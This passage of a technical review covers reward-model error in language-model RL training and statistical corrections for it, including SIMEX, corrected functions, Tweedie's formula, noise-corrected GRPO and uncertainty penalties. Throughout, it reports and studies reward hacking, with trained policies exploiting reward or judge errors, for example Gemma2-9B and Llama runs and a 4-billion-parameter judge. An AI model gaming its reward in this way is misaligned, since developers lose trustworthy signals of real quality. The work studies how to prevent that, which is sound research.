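| Lowest KL weight with one log-sigmoid reward | 0.020 | 0.005 |
| Responses in one training run | about 640,000 | about 33,000 |
| Policies compared at | equal divergence | equal training time |
| Main measure | wins over the starting model's better responses | wins over the starting model, adjusted for length |

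The KL weight is the most obvious possible explanation. The log-sigmoid rises by only 0.011 between a response four points above the reference and one five points above it. That rise multiplies the probability of the higher-scoring response relative to the other by 1.8 with a KL weight of 0.020, but by 9.8 with a weight of 0.005, so the flat part of the curve offers much less protection at the lower weight. Wang and colleagues trained on about 20 times as many responses, so shorter training cannot explain why their policies held up.

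The sigmoid may have done better than the log-sigmoid under otherwise the same conditions because Fu and colleagues gave the two functions different references. A weak penalty does not explain the difference, and neither do the functions' slopes well above the reference, where they are nearly parallel and the sigmoid also rises by 0.011 between four and five points. Fu and colleagues centred the log-sigmoid on the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores, as Wang and colleagues had, and the sigmoid on ordinary responses. If the reference scores for a prompt are normal with a standard deviation of 1, then four points above their mean the log-sigmoid is still about 1.9 times as steep as the averaged sigmoid. It flattens later and so leaves more reward for pursuing doubtful high scores, which was also the problem with the shifted sigmoid. A run with the log-sigmoid centred on ordinary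 responses would have tested this explanation.

Errors at low scores are another possible explanation. The log-sigmoid is steep at low scores and the sigmoid is flat, so by the noise-pull criterion the policy would learn more of those errors from the log-sigmoid, which is consistent with the hypothesis. Fu and colleagues believe low scores are relatively safe to optimise, but their results do not separate the effect of low-score errors from the effect of the different reference.

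None of the four groups varied the reward model's error by score while keeping everything else fixed. The hedging experiment comes closest to controlling the error, but its error was meant to be the same for correct and incorrect responses. Testing the hypothesis would require adding errors of a known size to low scores in some runs and to high scores in others, then comparing the raw score with a concave transform at equal divergence.

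### Reward errors and unstable critics

Extreme rewards can also harm training even when the reward model makes no errors. PPO's critic, the network that predicts future reward, learns by minimising squared error, so a few extreme rewards can dominate its training. Its poor predictions then distort the policy's updates. The log-sigmoid still allows extreme negative rewards. A response that scores 20 points below the reference gets a reward of about −20 under the log-sigmoid and about 0 under the sigmoid.

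Fu and colleagues regard the critic's stability as an important source of the sigmoid's benefit. They prove that if every reward lies between −1 and 1, the variance of the total reward the critic has to predict is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is now the factor by which PPO discounts later rewards. They set γ to 0.999, which makes this limit a million, far too high to explain the effect. A tighter argument is that the sigmoid reward itself lies between 0 and 1, so its variance is at most 0.25. The measured critic losses were also smaller and steadier with the sigmoid.

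Some of the failures look more like instability than hacking. When Gemma2-9B was trained on the raw score, it hacked the reward model for about 1,000 steps, then its score collapsed and its win rate fell to zero. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed similarly. A policy that was successfully exploiting the reward model would not lose score, so the optimisation had broken down by then.

In the January 2026 version, Fu and colleagues saw no hacking with GRPO on Gemma2-2B and credited GRPO's lack of a critic. In the newer runs, Llama 3.1 8B did hack under GRPO. Its win rate fell from 0.68 to 0.52 with the raw score but stayed at about 0.62 with the sigmoid. An unstable critic cannot have caused that decline, so reward error also matters, at least for this model. The gap between the raw score and the sigmoid was larger under PPO, which suggests that the critic causes much of the damage there, although GRPO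 also removes differences in scale by dividing rewards by their standard deviation within each group. The GRPO runs left out the log-sigmoid, so they cannot show whether its poor result came from an unstable critic or from errors in the reward.

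## Corrections from measurement-error statistics

The training experiments changed the shape of the reward but left its errors in place. Statisticians who work with unreliable measurements usually keep the transformation they want and correct for the error. Some of their methods make the transformed reward right on average for responses of a given true quality, while others estimate the average true reward of responses with a given score. The difference matters because a policy can respond only to scores. The worked examples are original calculations except where the text names a source.

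### Simulation extrapolation

Nobody can take the noise out of a single measurement, but adding more is easy. Cook and Stefanski (1994) built a correction on this in *Simulation-Extrapolation Estimation in Parametric Measurement Error Models*. Their method, SIMEX, adds noise in steps, records how the result drifts, and follows the drift back to the point of no noise. For a reward score whose error has standard deviation s, it works as follows:

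1. Choose several noise levels λ, starting from 0.
2. At each level, add normal random error with variance λs² to the score, so that the total error variance is (1 + λ)s².
3. Apply the transform and average the result over many random draws.
4. Fit a curve to these averages as a function of λ and read off its value at λ = −1, where the total error variance would be zero.

*Extrapolation Estimation for Nonparametric Regression with Measurement Error* (Song, Ayub and Shi, 2021) recommends 5 to 20 evenly spaced levels between 0 and 2, with at least 100 draws at each. *Generalizations to Corrections for the Effects of Measurement Error* (Spicker, Wallace and Yi, 2021) lists the usual curves as a straight line, a quadratic and a + b/(c + λ). The last is exact for the slope of a linear regression. In the earlier regression example, where noise flattens the slope to 80% of its true value, a quadratic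 through the levels 0, 0.5 and 1 recovers 98% of the true slope, and a + b/(c + λ) recovers all of it.

The table shows SIMEX applied to the log-sigmoid for a response whose true score equals the reference, so the correct reward is −0.693. The straight line uses only levels 0 and 1.

| Error s | Average at λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | Straight line at λ = −1 | Quadratic at λ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
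| 1 | −0.806 | −0.856 | −0.903 | −0.709 | −0.697 |
| 3 | −1.39 | −1.63 | −1.84 | −0.95 | −0.83 |

The quadratic removes nearly all of the Jensen bias when s = 1 but leaves about a fifth of it when s = 3. Stefanski and Cook (1993) explain in *Simulation-Extrapolation* that a quadratic tends to correct too little because the true curve often bends more sharply as λ approaches −1, while a quadratic bends at a constant rate. They don't regard slight undercorrection as a serious fault, because removing the last of the bias makes the estimate more variable.

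Their simulations used μ/(1 + exp(−μ)), a function closely related to the log-sigmoid. The theory that guarantees an unbiased result does not cover this function, but SIMEX with a quadratic still had less bias than both the uncorrected estimate and the jackknife, a standard alternative, at all four noise levels they tried.

Stefanski and Cook also show that the method needs only one measurement if the error variance is known, so it suits a reward that a judge computes once. For a response that scores exactly at the reference, with s = 1, the quadratic raises the log-sigmoid reward from −0.69 to −0.56. This looks too high for a response that really is at the reference, but the excess compensates for noise in the score, because a low score reduces the reward by more than an equally high score increases it.

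Correcting individual rewards takes little compute, since the developer adds noise to a number and does not have to run the judge again. Correcting the trained policy would take far more, since five noise levels with 100 draws each would require 500 training runs. Extrapolating the parameters of a large model also creates other problems. Nghiem and Potgieter (2018), in *Simulation—Selection—Extrapolation*, studied regressions with many candidate variables, most of them irrelevant. If an irrelevant variable gets a non-zero coefficient at even one noise level, extrapolation generally makes its final coefficient non-zero too, so they add a step that selects variables before extrapolating.

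SIMEX needs the right value of s. If a developer assumes half the true variance, even a perfect extrapolation in the first row of the table stops at −0.75, leaving about half of the bias. Its other requirements are less strict. For errors whose variance differs between cases, Spicker and colleagues point to empirical SIMEX, which requires repeated measurements. *Nonparametric simulation extrapolation for measurement error models* (2021) extends the method to errors that are not normal. In their textbook chapter *Simulation Extrapolation*, Carroll, Ruppert and colleagues consider the method suitable for any error that a computer can simulate.

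Küchenhoff, Mwalili and Lesaffre published a version of SIMEX for wrong labels in 2006, which mislabels the data further instead of adding noise. Lederer and Seibold's software package, *SIMEX- And MCSIMEX-Algorithm for Measurement Error Models*, implements it. In the earlier example of a checker that accepts 5% of wrong answers, a prompt with a true success rate of 1% had an observed rate of 5.95% (λ = 0). Accepting a further 5% of the rejected answers raises the rate to 10.65% (λ = 1). A straight line through these two points gives 1.2% at λ = −1, and a quadratic that also uses λ = 0.5 gives 1.0%.

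### Corrected functions

Sometimes a formula can replace the simulation. A corrected function h is one whose average over the noise equals the transform of the true reward:

average of h(r + e) = g(r), for every true reward r

For example, if g is the square, normal noise raises the average of the squared score by s², so the corrected function is the squared score minus s². If g is the exponential, the corrected function is exp(score − s²/2).

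A general recipe uses imaginary numbers. Richardson, Blette and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Confounding and Continuous Exposure Measurement Error Using Corrected Score Functions*, describe how to add simulated error multiplied by i, the square root of −1, to the measurement and average the real part of the result. For the square, adding i · s · Z to a score w, where Z is a standard normal draw, gives

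(w + i · s · Z)² = w² − s²Z² + 2i · w · s · Z

The real part averages w² − s², as before. Stefanski and Cook call the imaginary term "anti-measurement error" because on average it cancels the real error. SIMEX is meant to give the same result, since λ = −1 corresponds to adding noise with variance −s². *Estimating a nonlinear function of a normal mean* (Stefanski, Novick and Devanarayan, 2005) derives a version that a computer can simulate and has the lowest variance of any unbiased estimator.

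Unfortunately, the recipe does not work for every transform. Stefanski (1989), in *Unbiased Estimation of a Nonlinear Function of a Normal Mean*, proves that with normal errors a corrected function can exist only if g is entire, meaning that it stays finite and smooth when its input is any complex number. Being entire is necessary but not enough. The function exp(−r²/(2s²)) is entire and still has no corrected version. A sufficient condition is that the sum

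|g(0)| + |g′(0)| · s/√1! + |g″(0)| · s²/√2! + |g‴(0)| · s³/√3! + …

is finite. Polynomials, exponentials and sine waves meet it.

Neither of the concave transforms is entire. The logarithm is infinite at zero. The log-sigmoid, −log(1 + exp(−z)), is smooth for all real scores but infinite at z = πi, where exp(−z) = −1. Stefanski shows that the sigmoid has a singularity at the same point. Therefore, no function of a score with normal noise averages exactly to any of these transforms at every true reward. This is easier to see for a transform with a kink, because averaging over normal noise always produces a smooth curve.

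Stefanski offers an approximation for such cases:

h(score) = g(score) − ½ · s² · g″(score)

This correction subtracts the second-order Jensen bias, estimated at the observed score. It uses only the error's mean and variance, so the error need not be normal. For the log-sigmoid, it adds ½ · s² · σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) to the reward. With s = 1, this reduces the bias at the reference from −0.113 to about −0.01.

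The approximation breaks down when the noise is large. If s exceeds about 1.4, the corrected log-sigmoid is positive for very high scores and falls as the score rises. The problem is worse for the logarithm, because its correction, s²/(2 · score²), grows without limit as the score approaches zero. With s = 0.3, a score of 0.1 gets a corrected reward of −2.3 + 4.5 = 2.2, the same as an uncorrected score of 9. At this noise level, the corrected reward rises as the score falls below 0.3, so a policy would learn to write responses that the reward model rates close to zero.

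A developer could instead choose a concave transform that has an exact correction. One is 1 − exp(−z), which levels off at the top much as the log-sigmoid does and has the corrected version 1 − exp(−z − s²/2). But this transform is very steep at low scores, with a slope of 55 at z = −4, so it magnifies large errors there. Also, if every response is equally noisy, the correction only multiplies the penalty exp(−z) by a constant, which has the same effect on the optimal policy as raising β.

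### Average bias and selection

An unbiased reward can still lead an optimizer to the wrong response. Suppose response A has a true reward of 1, which the judge measures exactly, while response B has a true reward of 0, which the judge measures with a normal error of standard deviation 1. The developer applies the transform 1 − exp(−z) and keeps the response with the higher reward. A's transformed reward is 0.63. B's corrected reward averages exactly 0, which is its true transformed reward.

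| Reward given to B | Score at which B wins | How often B wins | Average transformed true reward of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected: 1 − exp(−score) | above 1 | 16% | 0.59 |
| Unbiased: 1 − exp(−score − 0.5) | above 0.5 | 31% | 0.53 |
| Expected value given the score: 1 − exp(−score/2 + 0.25) | above 2.5 | 0.6% | 0.64 |

The unbiased correction nearly doubles the rate at which the worse response wins because it removes the Jensen bias, which partly offset the winner's curse.

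The last column repeats the comparison over many prompts in which B's true reward varies, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Always choosing A would give 0.63. Selecting on the unbiased reward gives 0.53, which is worse than leaving the reward uncorrected. The third row replaces B's reward with the average transformed true reward of all responses that have B's score. This reward is biased for almost every individual response, and it penalises truly excellent ones. It still gives the best results because selection uses only the score. The best rule based on the score is to choose B when its expected reward at that score exceeds A's.

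The right correction therefore depends on how the optimizer uses the scores. An unbiased reward gives gradient training the correct target if the errors are repeat noise, but not if they are fixed. With fixed errors, removing the Jensen bias leaves only the part of the noise pull toward overrated responses. For s = β = 0.1, this correction raises the log-sigmoid's noise pull from 0.0225 to about 0.025 points at the reference, and from −0.004 to about 0.001 points when the score is four points above the reference.

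### Regression calibration and Tweedie's formula

Regression calibration replaces each noisy measurement with the expected true value given that measurement. Spicker and colleagues describe the usual linear version, which is the earlier formula for the average true reward at a given score, extended to the average of k independent scorings:

corrected score = μ + (score − μ) · V / (V + s²/k)

Here μ and V are the mean and variance of the true rewards. If V = 1 and s = 1, a single score of 2 in a population with mean 0 becomes 1. If four independent scorings averaged 2, that average would become 1.6.

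If all responses are equally noisy, this shrinkage halves every difference between raw scores, which only doubles the effective β. It becomes useful when the noise differs between responses, because then it can change their order, which an increasing transform of the score cannot do. For example, a score of 2 with s = 1.5 shrinks to 0.62, while a score of 1 with s = 0.5 shrinks to 0.80, so the response with the lower raw score ranks higher.

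Shrinking the score and then applying a curved transform is not quite right, because some uncertainty about the true reward remains. In the example with V = s = 1, the log-sigmoid is −0.13 at the raw score of 2 and −0.31 at the shrunken score of 1, while the expected log-sigmoid of the true reward is −0.36.

The linear formula can fail badly when bad responses have noisier scores. In the earlier best-of-N example, good responses have a true reward of 1, while bad ones have a true reward of −1 and errors three times as large. The raw score is unbiased at each level of quality, so SIMEX and corrected functions would leave a raw reward unchanged. The best straight line predicts a true reward of 1.33 for a score of 3, but responses that score 1, 2 and 3 have average true rewards of 0.76, 0.50 and −0.93. A developer with enough labelled responses could fit this falling curve directly and give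 a score of 3 a low reward.

That curve is m, the average true reward at each score. It is the best transform for maximising the average true reward. If the goal is to maximise the average of g(true reward) instead, the best reward is the average of g(true reward) at each score.

Tweedie's formula gives m without labels, if the errors are normal and independent of the true reward and have the same known variance:

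expected true reward = score + s² · (slope of log f at that score)

Here f is the density of the observed scores. In the upper tail f is falling, so log f has a negative slope and the formula lowers the score. Near a peak the slope is close to zero and the score hardly changes. If the scores are normal with mean 0 and variance 2, the slope of log f at a score of 2 is −1. With s = 1 the corrected score is 1, which agrees with regression calibration.

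The slope is hard to estimate from a limited number of scores, especially in the tail that the policy will move into. In *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes*, Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026) criticise the common practice of smoothing the observed scores and inserting the slope into the formula, because the result may not match any possible distribution of true values. One easily checked symptom is a corrected score that falls as the observed score rises. Under the formula's assumptions, the expected true reward always rises with the score, so a fall is a sign of a poor slope estimate or of errors that break the assumptions. Polson and colleagues prefer methods that first fit a distribution of true values, which guarantees a consistent answer.

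### Deconvolution

Deconvolution recovers the whole distribution of true rewards from the distribution of scores. It uses the characteristic function φ(t), which describes a distribution by its strength at each frequency t. Low frequencies carry the broad shape and high frequencies the fine detail. If the error is independent of the true reward, the characteristic functions multiply:

φ of scores(t) = φ of true rewards(t) · φ of errors(t)

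Dividing by the last factor and reversing the Fourier transform gives the density of true rewards at r:

f(r) = (1/2π) · ∫ exp(−itr) · φ of scores(t) / φ of errors(t) dt

For normal errors, φ_errors(t) is exp(−s²t²/2), so dividing by it multiplies both the observed signal and the sampling error at frequency t by exp(s²t²/2). With s = 1, this factor is 7 at t = 2, 90 at t = 3 and about 3,000 at t = 4. With n scores, the sampling error before division is around 1/√n at each frequency, and after division it exceeds the signal once t passes roughly √(log n)/s. With s = 1, that limit is 3.0 for 10,000 scores and 3.7 for a million, and doubling it from 3.0 would take 10¹⁶ scores. The accuracy of deconvolution therefore improves only with the logarithm of the sample size when the errors are normal. Laplace errors are much easier to correct for, because the factor grows like t² rather than exp(s²t²/2).

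The other methods have the same limitation. Song and colleagues note that smoothing noisy measurements and then extrapolating to λ = −1 requires a normal curve with negative variance when the smoothing is finer than the error. Stefanski shows that correcting a suitable smoothing curve gives a deconvolution method.

Once the distribution of true rewards has been estimated, Bayes' rule gives the expected g(true reward) at each score. This average is less sensitive to fine detail than the density is, so a rough estimate of the distribution may be good enough. The average is least reliable at extreme scores, where it depends on the tails of both the true-reward and noise distributions.

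### What a developer would need to know

| Method | What it estimates | Main inputs | Depends on the mix of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMEX | g(true reward), right on average | error variance | no |
| Corrected function | g(true reward), right on average | error variance and a suitable g | no |
| Regression calibration | expected true reward given the score | labelled responses, or repeated scores | yes |
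| Tweedie's formula | expected true reward given the score | error variance, many scores | yes |
| Deconvolution | distribution of true rewards | full error distribution, many scores | yes |

All these methods need outside information about the error. Spicker and colleagues list three sources: repeated measurements, a validation sample with true values, and an instrument, which is a second variable related to the measurement only through the true value.

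Repeated scoring is the cheapest way to estimate the error variance, but it measures only repeat noise, which is the variation between scores of the same response. If a reward model always gives the same response the same score, the estimated variance is zero and SIMEX changes nothing. If a judge has repeat noise with standard deviation 0.3 and fixed errors, which recur each time it scores a response, with standard deviation 1, repeated scoring captures only 8% of the error variance. If true rewards have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, regression calibration with that estimate shrinks a score of 2 to 1.83, when the correct value is 0.96. For repeat noise alone, averaging several scores before the transform is simpler than any of these corrections, though a developer can also average first and then use SIMEX on the remaining noise.

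A second reward model could serve as an instrumental variable if its errors were independent of the first model's. That assumption is hard to defend when both models were trained on similar preference data. Spicker and colleagues warn that an invalid instrument can introduce a large bias even where the original measurement error had little effect.

Labelled responses are the best source of information about reward model error, since they reveal both repeat noise and fixed errors. *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates* (Shaw and Shepherd, 2026) illustrates the use of a labelled sample with medical records of 10,335 mothers and their children. A research nurse checked 996 pairs by hand. The records were wrong about childhood asthma for 10.4% of these pairs, but only 57% of the recorded diagnoses were correct. A reward model with good overall accuracy could be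 just as unreliable among the responses it rates highly.

The researchers chose the records for the nurse's sample in several waves, using the earlier waves to find the most informative records for the later ones. A developer could similarly label more high-scoring responses, because training will make those common. This does not distort the estimated true reward at each score, as long as the choice of responses depends only on the score.

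Shaw and Shepherd recommend using the labels for multiple imputation in many settings. The analyst uses the checked sample to model the true values from the recorded ones, draws several plausible true values for each unchecked record, repeats the analysis with each set of draws and combines the results. For rewards, a developer could draw plausible true rewards for each response and average g over them. This estimates the expected transformed reward and avoids the mistake of applying g to an average reward.

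Human labels also contain errors. Shaw and Shepherd distinguish a validation sample, which contains the truth, from a calibration sample, which contains measurements with only random error. Random error in the labels adds noise to the estimated curve but no bias. If the labellers share a bias with the reward model, such as favouring longer answers, neither kind of sample will reveal it.

Errors can also be correlated. If a medical record has the wrong date of diagnosis, every variable measured at diagnosis will be wrong. Likewise, an error in the reference score affects all the centred scores for a prompt. A correction that treats these errors as independent will underestimate how far the whole group has moved along the curve.

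The last requirement is a stable population. Suppose that true rewards start with mean 0, and that true rewards and errors both have variance 1, so the expected true reward at a score of 2 is 1. If training raises the average true reward by one point and leaves the errors alone, that expected reward rises to 1.5. If the policy instead learns to exploit the reward model, so that the errors average one point and true rewards do not improve, it falls to 0.5. The scores have the same distribution in both cases, so distinguishing them requires new labels.

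SIMEX and corrected functions don't depend on the distribution of true rewards, so they remain valid when the policy's responses improve generally. They are still wrong in the second case, because they assume that errors average to zero. Developers therefore have to choose between corrections that suit an optimizer but need fresh labels as the policy changes, and corrections that need less upkeep but remove a bias that matters mainly for repeat noise.

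### Precedents in medicine and in model evaluation

The nearest medical precedent is choosing rules for what to prescribe at each stage of treatment, given the patient's history. Statisticians often estimate these rules with Q-learning, a method from reinforcement learning. It works backwards, first estimating the best treatment at the final stage and then the best earlier treatment, assuming the patient will get the best one later.

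Liu and He (2024), in *Dynamic Treatment Regimes with Replicated Observations Available for Error-prone Covariates*, add regression calibration to this method. Their example is a depression trial in which clinicians and patients each reported symptom severity, and they treat the two reports as repeated measurements of one true value. They replace the reports with an estimate of the true severity at every stage, fit the model to these estimates and apply the resulting rule to them. The correction gives consistent estimates if the model is linear and reduces the bias if it is not.

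Here the error is in what the doctor knows about the patient, and the treatment rule cannot change that error. But a language model can influence which errors occur, because it writes the responses that the reward model scores.

The same two statisticians study errors in the outcome, which are closer to errors in a reward, in *Q-learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes with Misclassified Binary Outcome* (Liu and He, 2024). Some people in a programme to stop smoking say that they have quit when they have not. If a is the share of continuing smokers who report success and b is the share of quitters who report failure, then

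reported success rate = a + (1 − a − b) · true success rate

The method estimates a, b and the treatment effects together. It uses reported outcomes for everyone and true outcomes for a validated subsample, and it requires a + b to be less than 1.

Liu and He assume that a and b do not depend on the treatment. The reported success rate then rises with the true one, so with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the same treatment looks best before and after the correction. Reward hacking corresponds to the case this assumption excludes. Suppose that 30% of smokers quit with a nicotine patch and 25% with counselling, but 10% of the counselled patients who still smoke say they have quit. The reported success rate for counselling is then 32.5%. A rule that maximises reported success would prescribe counselling, and correcting with one pair of error rates for both treatments would not reverse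 the choice.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares both kinds of correction for AI judges. Both are used to estimate how often people prefer one model's answers to another's, from many AI verdicts and a small set of human ones. The older Rogan–Gladen estimator uses the judge's measured error rates to work back from its average verdict to the human preference rate. Prediction-powered inference takes the judge's average verdict and subtracts the average difference between the judge's and people's verdicts in the human-labelled set. The most efficient method replaces each AI verdict with the estimated probability, given that verdict, that people prefer the first model's answer, and uses the labelled set to remove any remaining bias.

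Inverting the error rates makes estimates noisier, which is easiest to see with a poor judge that gets 60% of both wins and losses right. For the estimate to be unbiased whichever outcome is true, a "win" verdict has to count as 3 and a "loss" verdict as −2. By contrast, if half of the comparisons are true wins, the expected human verdict is 0.6 after a "win" and 0.4 after a "loss". In simulations by Chen and colleagues, the Rogan–Gladen estimator's confidence intervals with such a judge were about ten times as wide as those of the efficient method.

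The same ordering held in real data from Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two models. The calibration set was 10% of the human verdicts, and GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 each judged three pairs of models. Without correction, the 90% confidence intervals missed the true win rate every time for three of the six combinations of judge and pair. The efficient method's intervals contained the true rate close to 90% of the time and were 0.27 to 0.30 wide. The Rogan–Gladen intervals always contained it but were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which is nearly useless for a quantity between 0 and 1.

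These results support estimating the truth from the judge's verdict rather than inverting the judge's errors, but they come from an easier task than training. The two models' answers were already written, and the labelled comparisons were a random sample from the same pool. Chen and colleagues leave changes in the answers between calibration and use to future work, and reinforcement learning changes the answers at every update.

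## Corrections tested in reinforcement learning

The Rogan–Gladen estimator corrects an average verdict, but reinforcement learning needs a corrected reward for every response. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2020) derived such a reward for game-playing agents, and later work adapted it to language models. Other researchers have tried to discount continuous scores that look unreliable. Worked examples in this section are original calculations unless a source is cited.

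### Inverting the error rates

The method starts from a confusion matrix, which gives the probability of each observed reward for each true one. Suppose a checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones:

| | Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Correct answer | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Multiplying the inverse of this matrix by the true rewards, here 0 and 1, gives the surrogate reward. An accepted answer gets a reward of 0.9/0.7 = 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7 = −0.14. The average reward is then exactly 1 for correct answers and exactly 0 for wrong ones. The divisor 0.7 is one minus the sum of the two error rates. In the bound that Wang, Liu and Li prove for one algorithm, the correction increases the number of samples needed by a factor of up to 1/0.7², or about 2. If both error rates were 40%, the factor would be up to 25.

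"Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards" tests a surrogate reward that corrects for noise using the rates at which rewards are misreported. In CartPole, a game in which the agent earns +1 for every step that it keeps a pole balanced, some of the rewards were changed to −1. At a high noise level, one standard algorithm scored 17 out of 200 with the noisy rewards and 186 with the surrogate. On five Atari games, the surrogate with estimated error rates raised scores by an average of 84.6% at 10% noise and 80.8% at 30%, though at 30% the score on Seaquest fell from 409 to 262.

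CartPole exaggerates how much a language model would gain from correcting noisy rewards. If more than half of the +1 rewards become −1, each extra step lowers the expected total reward, so the agent does best by dropping the pole. A language model usually gets one reward per response, and adding a constant to all of those rewards doesn't change which responses are best.

Wang, Liu and Li estimate the error rates by treating the most common reward for a repeated situation and action as the true one. This works when the noise varies between repeats, but it misses errors that are the same every time.

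### Correcting GRPO

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, apply the surrogate reward to language models. If a checker accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of correct ones, the corrected reward is

(verdict − a) / (1 − a − b), where the verdict is 1 or 0

The experiments mostly use Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. Random errors multiply its average gradient by 1 − a − b, and the correction restores the gradient's original size.

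In ordinary GRPO, reward errors multiply the average gradient by (1 − a − b) times the ratio of the true standard deviation to the observed one. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, 70% of the gradient remains on a prompt that the policy answers correctly half the time, but only 23% remains on a prompt with a 1% success rate. Correcting the rewards alone has no effect, because GRPO's normalization cancels any shift or rescaling. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also subtract the variance that the errors add from the observed variance, and divide by the square root of the result.

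The realistic tests used a threshold to turn the scores of existing reward models into pass or fail verdicts. The largest gain came on school mathematics, where a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained with Dr. GRPO reached 59.2% with the correction and 52.5% without it, a difference of 6.7 points. The other three combinations of policy and reward model gained between 2.3 and 4.5 points. On a code benchmark, where the reward model accepted 53% of wrong programs, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

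These gains are hard to attribute to removing errors. The experiments use one pair of error rates for all prompts, so under Dr. GRPO the correction multiplies every advantage (a reward minus its group's average) by the same number, which is 1.7 for the reward model with the largest gain. Keeping the uncorrected verdicts and dividing the KL weight by 1.7 would give the same optimal policy. A comparison with uncorrected runs at several KL weights would show whether using the error rates has any benefit beyond that of changing the KL weight.

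The GRPO runs also give an unintended measure of chance variation, because correcting only the rewards in theory gives the same updates as no correction. Accuracy still fell from 76.5% to 72.8% with one reward model and rose from 72.4% to 73.1% with the other. El Mansouri and colleagues take the fall as evidence that the variance correction is necessary, but it could equally be the normal difference between two training runs. The full correction gained 2.7 and 2.8 points, which is less than the 3.7-point fall.

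The variance correction can also fail on hard prompts. Suppose the checker accepts one answer out of 16, again with a = 0.1 and b = 0.2. The acceptance is probably a false positive, and the estimated true variance is −0.05. The algorithm replaces negative estimates with a small positive floor. Dividing by the square root of that floor gives the accepted answer a very large advantage.

The correction assumes that errors occur at random among correct answers and among incorrect ones, so it does not cover a reward model's fixed errors. The estimated error rates also may not apply to the policy's own answers. To estimate them, the researchers set aside 20% of the training problems and made wrong answers by changing numbers in correct solutions or adding bugs to correct code. These mistakes may be easier to spot than the policy's own.

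### Random errors that cost little

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, asked how much damage errors do when nobody corrects them. They trained models with GRPO on 374 short Python problems, each with three unit tests, and measured the share of tests passed on 90 other problems. In the main experiment they inverted every test result for all 16 answers to a prompt at once, with a fixed probability each time the prompt came up. The results for Qwen3 8B, which passed 48.7% of tests before training, average two late checkpoints over three to six runs:

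| Chance of inverting a group | Late score | Change from clean training, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.890 | – |
| 10% | 0.884 | −0.6 |
| 20% | 0.884 | −0.6 |
| 30% | 0.870 | −2.0 |
| 40% | 0.806 | −8.4 |
| 50% | 0.355 | −53.5 |

The 95% interval for the change at 20% noise runs from a 2.9-point loss to a 1.8-point gain, so a moderate loss remains possible. Results were similar on graduate-level science questions, where single runs peaked at 60.0% with clean training and 60.3% with 30% noise.

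Inverting the rewards of a whole group exactly reverses the sign of its advantages. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is 1 − 2p times the clean one, so it keeps the correct sign for any p below one half. Errors that affect answers separately also disrupt the ranking within a group, and they did more damage. When 10% of answers, selected independently, had all their test results inverted, the final score for Qwen3 8B was 0.863, compared with 0.884 for clean training. Inverting 10% of individual test results gave 0.852. Each figure comes from two runs.

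The losses were larger in El Mansouri and colleagues' simulations. With independent errors of 10% and 20%, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 52.2% to 39.5%, and the correction raised it to 45.2%. The two studies used different tasks and models, but the KL penalty may also contribute to the difference. Plesner and colleagues trained without one, and their optimiser adapts its step size to recent gradients, so a uniformly smaller gradient has little effect on training. With a KL penalty of fixed weight, a smaller reward gradient makes the penalty relatively stronger, and the policy stops improving sooner.

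A single pair of error rates determines only how far to rescale the reward, and a developer can achieve the same by trying a few KL weights, without a labelled set of 1,500 problems. Labels are more useful if the error rates differ between prompts in a known way. For example, if a checker rejects 5% of correct numerical answers and 45% of correct algebraic ones, Dr. GRPO gives the algebraic prompts only 58% of the weight of the numerical ones. Correcting each type of prompt with its own error rates would restore the balance. El Mansouri and colleagues leave this to future work.

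Plesner and colleagues also tested errors that a policy can exploit, by replacing the unit tests with AI judges that predicted whether each test would pass. The peak score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge but only 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. With the smaller judge, the score then fell to 0.652 while the scores the judge gave kept rising. Both judges recognised more than 90% of passing tests, but the smaller one also accepted many failures. There was one run per judge, and the researchers say only that the pattern is consistent with overoptimization. Even so, using the smaller judge lowered the peak score by about 20 points, far more than randomly inverting 30% of groups did.

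### Discounting uncertain scores

For continuous scores, the usual approach is to estimate how uncertain each score is and trust the uncertain ones less. This began with ensembles of reward models. In 2023 Coste and colleagues trained several reward models and optimised a cautious combination of their scores, such as the lowest score or the average minus a multiple of the variance. The average minus a multiple of the variance has the same form as the pessimistic reward μ − s²/(2β). According to Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Eisenstein and colleagues soon found that a policy can still exploit a flaw that all the reward models share.

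*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gets an uncertainty estimate from a single model that outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each response. Training fits both to ordinary preference pairs. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO on several rewards and used GPT-4o-mini to judge the policy's answers against GPT-4o's. Before training, the policy won 14.6% of comparisons.

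| Reward | Highest win rate | Step of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Single ordinary reward model | 49.1% | 640 |
| Five models, average | 47.0% | 896 |
| Five models, lowest score | 50.3% | 896 |
| Five models, average minus half the variance | 47.8% | 896 |
| Mean minus uncertainty penalty | 54.7% | 960 |

With the penalty, the policy trained for 50% more steps before overoptimization began and reached a higher peak performance, but performance still declined afterwards. A penalty five times as strong prevented the policy from learning stably.

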